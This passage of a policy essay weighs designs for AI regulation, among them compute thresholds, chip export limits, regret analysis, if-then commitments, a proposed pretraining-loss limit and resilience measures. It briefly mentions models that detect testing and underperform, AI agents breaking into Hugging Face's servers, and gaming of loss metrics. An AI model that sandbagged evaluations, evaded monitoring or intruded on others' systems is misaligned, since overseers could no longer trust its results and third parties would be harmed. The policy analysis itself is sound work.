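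Lowering the threshold also has a drawback. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers as part of a regulatory framework. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) says the framework would let governments block dangerous models and fine companies in proportion to their worldwide revenue. A draft bill based on the framework reached the press in October. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company wrote it because congressional offices wanted to see its ideas in legislative form (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

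In a post carried in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks asked whether 10^25 was "still the frontier" and warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Training costs partly support his warning. A widely used Nvidia chip, the H100, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour that costs $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A revenue test like California's would exempt such start-ups, including any that built something dangerous, and more start-ups will be able to build such things as efficiency rises.

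### Chip limits that reached ordinary processors

Thresholds can also come to cover things that nobody meant to regulate. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of the fastest AI chips to China, and it expanded the rules a year later. The rules define a chip by a performance score, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved.

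CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 900 chip products and found that some central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips at the heart of most computers, had begun to exceed the limits. Three CPUs from Tachyum and a Tesla chip might need a full licence for export to China, and 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre processors appeared to need an expedited one. The department probably did not intend this, since it left general-purpose processors out of the AI chip rules but listed them in a separate anti-terrorism control that it updated at the same time.

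CPU designers had started to include circuits that multiply and add tables of numbers, the basic arithmetic of AI. A processor with 64 cores, each performing 2,048 eight-bit operations per cycle, performs 393 trillion operations a second when it runs at 3 billion cycles a second. Its score is 393 × 8, or about 3,150. The expedited category usually starts at 2,400 and the full licence at 4,800. At 1.9 billion cycles a second, the same chip scores only about 1,990 and falls below both thresholds. Many processors can run at either speed, and CSET found that the department had not said which one exporters should use.

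The department's method of catching evasion didn't fit CPUs either. Chip factories have to look more closely at designs that combine more than 50 billion transistors with a kind of fast memory that AI chips usually have but CPUs rarely do. CSET expected American companies to respond by selling versions for China with the AI circuits disabled, and thought Chinese customers might turn to domestic processors for fear of losing access to American ones.

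Threshold rules have therefore failed by covering too little in one case and too much in another. Better algorithms let developers build capable models that stayed below a threshold meant to cover them, and better hardware pushed ordinary processors past one meant for something else.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, treated 10^26 training operations as the frontier and limited most countries outside a group of 18 allies to the equivalent of 49,901 H100 chips each through 2027. Because the limit was on total computing power, it would allow fewer chips as chips got faster. CSIS calculated that it would allow about 13,200 of a newer Nvidia chip, or about 6,400 of whatever was current in 2027. A country at its limit would fall further behind countries without one, although better algorithms would let it do more with the same computing power.

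According to CSIS, the aim was to keep those countries at least a generation behind the frontier. Yet a country that used all 49,901 H100s on a single model would perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days. The limit might still have made such a project expensive and conspicuous. Nobody found out, because in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

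### New capabilities or new governments?

Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. The revocation can't have been a response to R1, and the Republican Party's platform had promised it six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that no known model crossed the order's main threshold of 10^26 operations until the following month. The threshold was removed because of an election, before anyone could learn whether it was set at the right level.

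A change of government was also the main reason the AI Diffusion Rule was withdrawn. Officials objected that the rule burdened American companies and offended countries in the middle tier. DeepSeek could have been a reason either to tighten the rule or to abandon it, so it doesn't explain the choice.

The June 2026 order is the best evidence that capability can change policy, because the same president was in office before and after the change. His administration spent its first year removing oversight of AI, then asked for early access to new models once they had become much better at cyberattacks. Critics on several sides noticed the reversal. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) argued in May that the administration was hastily rebuilding a worse version of the oversight it had removed.

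Politics played a part even here. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), saw a "vibe shift" in the administration but thought its first priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". The June order also applied to OpenAI and Google, however, so a quarrel with Anthropic is probably not the whole explanation. It may better explain how officials used their influence afterwards than why they wanted to see new models early.

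*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late June some executives who had supported deregulation were calling Trump's improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. Without a standing rule, companies had no published threshold to plan around and depended on officials' decisions about each model.

Legislatures hardly changed their rules when AI capabilities disappointed or surprised. The EU amended its AI Act in 2026 but kept the 10^25 training-compute threshold. California kept its 10^26 threshold through the disappointment over GPT-5 and the surprise that followed. These thresholds lasted because changing them takes a vote or a formal procedure, which made them less responsive to both shifts in mood and new evidence.

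Keeping the 2023 order, which would have required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models, would have helped the United States only if the Commerce Department had used its power to lower the reporting threshold. At 10^26 operations, the threshold would have excluded most of the Claude models of 2026. Before December 2026, officials who relied on public estimates of training compute would have had little reason to think they needed to lower it.

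## Which kinds of rule survive a wrong forecast

Legislators have to rely on some forecast, as California's did when they set a compute threshold, but they can choose what happens if the forecast is wrong. They can impose duties now, wait for more evidence, tie duties to a measurement or give a rule an expiry date. They can also fund protections that would be useful however AI develops.

### Three designs in three futures

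Suppose a legislature worries that AI agents will break into other organisations' computers. A fixed rule would require all large developers to carry out strict security checks from next year. A policy of waiting would mean doing nothing until the damage is obvious. A triggered rule would require developers to run cheap tests now and start the strict checks only when a model reaches a set level of hacking ability. The costs below are invented and include both the burden on developers and any damage.

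| Design | Progress stalls | Progress arrives as expected | Progress arrives early | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rule | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Waiting | 0 | 60 | 100 | 70 |
| Triggered rule | 5 | 35 | 55 | 25 |

Regret is how much more a design costs than the cheapest design in the same future. If progress stalls, waiting is cheapest, so the fixed rule has a regret of 30 and the triggered rule a regret of 5. In the other two futures the fixed rule is cheapest, so waiting has a regret of 30 or 70 and the triggered rule a regret of 5 or 25. A legislature that wants to keep its largest regret small should choose the triggered rule, because its regret is at most 25, compared with 30 for the fixed rule and 70 for waiting.

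That choice depends on how quickly someone notices that a model has reached the trigger. In the early future, the triggered rule's cost of 55 consists of 5 for tests, 30 for checks and 20 for damage done before anyone notices. Its regret is the damage plus 5, so the fixed rule is the better choice once the damage exceeds 25. If damage builds up at 2 a week, the triggered rule remains the better choice only if someone notices within twelve and a half weeks. Australia's government took about that long to learn of the Medicare breach.

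The fixed rule looks steady only because the example assumes it covers the right models. If it missed some and allowed damage of 50 in the early future, it would cost 80 there. The triggered rule would then be the cheapest design in that future, and its largest regret would fall to 5.

Regret also doesn't account for how likely each future is. If all three are equally likely, the fixed rule is slightly better, with an average cost of 30 against 31.7 for the triggered rule. If a stall has a 50% chance and early arrival 10%, the triggered rule's average cost is 22. Waiting has the lowest average cost only if the chance of a stall is above 83%, and that threshold may be higher. A stall seemed more plausible after GPT-5's launch than it does after the acceleration of 2026, which is a reason to impose more duties now.

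Adding a bad option can change which design has the smallest maximum regret. Suppose someone proposes a total ban that would cost 100, 100 and 20. Its maximum regret is 100, so nobody using this method would pick it. But it has the lowest cost in the early future, which raises the triggered rule's maximum regret to 35 and makes the fixed rule the best choice. Legislators should therefore compare only options they might adopt.

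### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

An expiry date can reduce the loss a fixed rule causes if progress stalls. If the rule in the example lapses halfway through unless legislators renew it, the loss in a stall is 15 instead of 30. The largest regret then falls to 15, lower than for any design in the table, provided that legislators renew the rule whenever it is still needed.

Legislators may not renew an expiring rule in time. In July 2023 the US programme that set security standards for chemical plants lapsed because one senator objected to a quick vote, although the House of Representatives had just voted 409 to 1 to extend it. If a similar lapse happened in the future where advanced AI arrives early, and it caused half the damage that waiting would, the expiring rule would cost 65 and have a regret of 35.

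A compulsory review without an expiry date leaves the rule in place if legislators do nothing. This is safer when a missing rule would do more harm than an unnecessary one, as in the example. An expiry date makes more sense for a rule that is expensive even when it works, or one whose beneficiaries would block its repeal.

The reviewers also have to ask the right question and be able to act on the answer. Reviewers of the US biofuel mandate didn't ask the right question, and reviewers of California's SB 53 can't act on what they find.

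### If-then commitments

A triggered rule for AI usually takes the form of an if-then commitment. In the standard version (Karnofsky 2024), if a model has capability X, the company must have protections Y in place and will delay deployment if necessary. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), people can support such a commitment without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent. A sceptic who thinks no model will ever help a novice build a biological weapon gives up little by promising to act if one does.

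By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would write something similar. The condition can be a demonstrated harm instead of a capability. Transformer described a related proposal for a blueprint that would also match such harms to possible policy responses. A break-in by an AI agent is easier to recognise than a general ability to break in, but a rule that takes effect only after a break-in does not protect the first victim.

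A capability trigger works only if a test can reliably detect the capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. If 10% succeed without help and 30% with it, about 60 people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the model raises success only to 15%, the test would need nearly 700 per group. Agreeing to a trigger therefore commits even a sceptic, who doubts it will ever be met, to some testing. A company could also release several new models before a large trial finished.

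Someone also has to enforce the commitment. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy was a voluntary pledge, which Sarah Myers West, in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, summarises as a promise to stop building models whose capabilities outstripped the company's ability to control them. As the title indicates, Anthropic later loosened the pledge under competitive pressure. A company that sets its own conditions for stopping can change them just when complying is about to become expensive. Mink, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

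The wording of a commitment matters as much as its enforcement. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause AI development if a model showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have now met or nearly met such conditions, so companies should pause. But it is easy to choose conditions in hindsight that have already come true, and behaviour that "looks like" deception could appear in a model too weak to harm anyone. A usable trigger needs a named test, a score, and a level of danger that both sides accept before they see the result.

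### Pachocki's limit on loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) has since proposed a trigger that would not require anyone to guess which dangerous ability comes next. He argues that companies should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. He expresses the loss as log-perplexity. On the usual natural-log scale, a value of 0.69 means that the model gives the correct next word fragment a geometric-average probability of about 50%.

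Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Pachocki also expects the main methods of checking models to become less reliable. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross one until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

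The response would have to be ready early. OpenAI's models would have taken about eleven months to cross a window 0.02 wide at the pace Cotra and Denain calculated for 2022 to 2025, but would take less than seven weeks at the pace of 2026.

Companies' figures are also hard to compare because their software cuts text into fragments differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more fragments per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per fragment. If a model's total loss on a passage is 700, its loss per fragment is 0.70 with 1,000 fragments and 0.56 with 1,250, although it predicts the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test. Mowshowitz suggests comparing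 each company's models with its own earlier ones until such a test exists.

### What a limit on loss would miss

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit, mainly that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) gives one of his examples. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability, against o3's 149. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

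A company could also make its loss look worse without weakening its model, and Kaplan thinks this would cost almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately crude example, a capable model that never produces the letter Z. If the model gives Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing the letter is infinite. More subtly, a model with a loss of 0.68 could give a one-in-a-billion probability to certain fragments that make up 1% of the test. Its loss would rise to about 0.88, hiding more than a year of progress at the 2026 pace.

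Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. They admit that honest changes can be hard to tell from cheating, since a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several fragments of text at once.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The obvious remedy is to limit both kinds of training, which requires a second measurement.

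Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also keep looking for better training methods while the limit held. If research continued at its 2026 pace during a four-month pause, a company could save up improvements that lower loss by about 0.05 and apply them all at once when the pause ended. That is two and a half times the width of Pachocki's window. Research would probably be slower without large training runs to test it, but rivals could also steal the unused methods.

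Larsen and colleagues still favour the loss limit, because delay gives people more time to prepare and a flawed standard can be improved. They consider whether the limit might crowd out better rules, but think the benefit of establishing any real limit would probably outweigh that harm. This is plausible if the first agreement includes a procedure for adding other measures. Without one, companies could treat compliance with the limit as proof that they had done enough.

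### Measurements from inside the companies

Kaplan wants to track loss together with a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last of these could give a warning even if no public model had changed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on three subjects:

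- how much AI research and development AI itself performs
- how well people oversee the actions of AI agents
- how the company divides its computing power

Anthropic published its own figures and plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Outside access does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR interviewed Anthropic's employees and analysed about eleven weeks of internal data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A regulator could solve part of this problem by reading the evidence in confidence, as the FDA does with drug companies'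 data.

The figures on computing power could support a rule that doesn't depend on AI reaching a particular capability. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals every two weeks for an auditor to check. In their example, a company cuts the share of computing power it uses to make AI more capable from 66% to 20% and uses much of the rest to serve customers. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat by using outside computers or mislabelling research.

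This rule would slow progress without anyone having to decide which model is dangerous, but only if computing power limits research. If efficiency kept rising sixfold a year, it would make up for the example's 3.3-fold cut in about eight months. Efficiency would probably rise more slowly than that, because researchers also need computing power to find better methods.

### A trigger is also a forecast

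Whoever writes a trigger has to predict which measurement will matter. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new laws mostly assumed larger pretraining runs would lead to more advanced AI, while companies were turning to other methods. Later evidence supported him. GPT-5 used less computing power for pretraining than its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on its capabilities index has been almost twice as fast since April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's loss was still falling slowly then, so a trigger based on loss would have missed the change.

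Then pretraining began to improve again, and loss fell sharply in 2026. Caputo was right to criticize the old assumption, but if a legislature had adopted the opposite assumption in 2025 and stopped watching pretraining, its rule would have failed within about a year.

Tests of ability fail for a different reason: models outgrow them. Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. A rule triggered by a score of 95% would never take effect, and one triggered by a score of 90% would treat very different models alike.

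Harder tests have stopped being useful sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data. Models' scores rose from about 20% to nearly the maximum in fifteen months. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure without writing new tasks. If a law applied only to models that could complete 40-hour tasks, officials would have to pay for new tasks before they could tell whether it covered a given model.

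Using several measurements reduces the risk of relying on the wrong one. Suppose a regulator has four, each of which would miss a real danger 30% of the time. If their errors were independent and any one measurement could trigger the rule, the rule would miss the danger less than 1% of the time. But if each also had a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the regulator would have a 34% chance of at least one that year. The errors probably aren't independent, since a model that can detect testing could underperform on several tests at once. A sensible response to one alarm would be closer inspection, with heavier duties only if the inspection confirmed the danger.

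### Protections that need no trigger

Some policies help even if regulators choose the wrong thing to measure. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is safer whether an AI agent, a criminal or a faulty update caused the failure. Incident reports help a regulator find ordinary security problems even if AI never improves again, and they shorten the delay that the triggered rule depends on.

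Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make this kind of resilience central to their approach and call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and strong models to remain widely available, so they think aligning the models and keeping them out of the wrong hands is not enough. But they also think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, which limits how fast AI can transform society. Their position develops Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

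Kapoor and colleagues also want to reform institutions as well as protect them. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, slow clinical trials will limit the benefit to patients, so they would ask which parts of drug testing could safely be faster. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and people who treat existing rules as fixed.

They doubt that AI will drive sudden progress, partly because expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in a test of open-ended research. They think the gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks with checkable answers is growing, and plan to repeat the test with newer models. Their case for resilience does not depend on the gap lasting, since hospitals should have backups either way.

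The main objection is that resilience may come too slowly for a sudden jump in ability. Replacing old software in thousands of hospitals can take years, while OpenAI's loss began falling seven times faster within a single year. Slow adoption of AI protects people from some of its effects but not from attacks, because an attacker can use AI against a hospital that hasn't adopted it. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that because progress is rapid, transparency alone is no longer enough and governments need a larger role. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments define that role, but its point about speed also applies to incident reporting, since a report can't undo the damage it describes.

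In the earlier example, suppose the legislature adds a package of backups and incident reporting to the triggered rule. The package costs 8, saves 6 in every future by preventing ordinary failures, and halves the early damage of 20 if it is ready before progress arrives. In that case, the combined costs in the three futures are 7, 37 and 47, and the largest regret falls from 25 to 17. If the package is late, the cost in the early future is 57 and the largest regret rises to 27. The package could reduce the largest regret by 8 or increase it by 2, so it is worth adding if it has more than a one in five chance of being ready in time.
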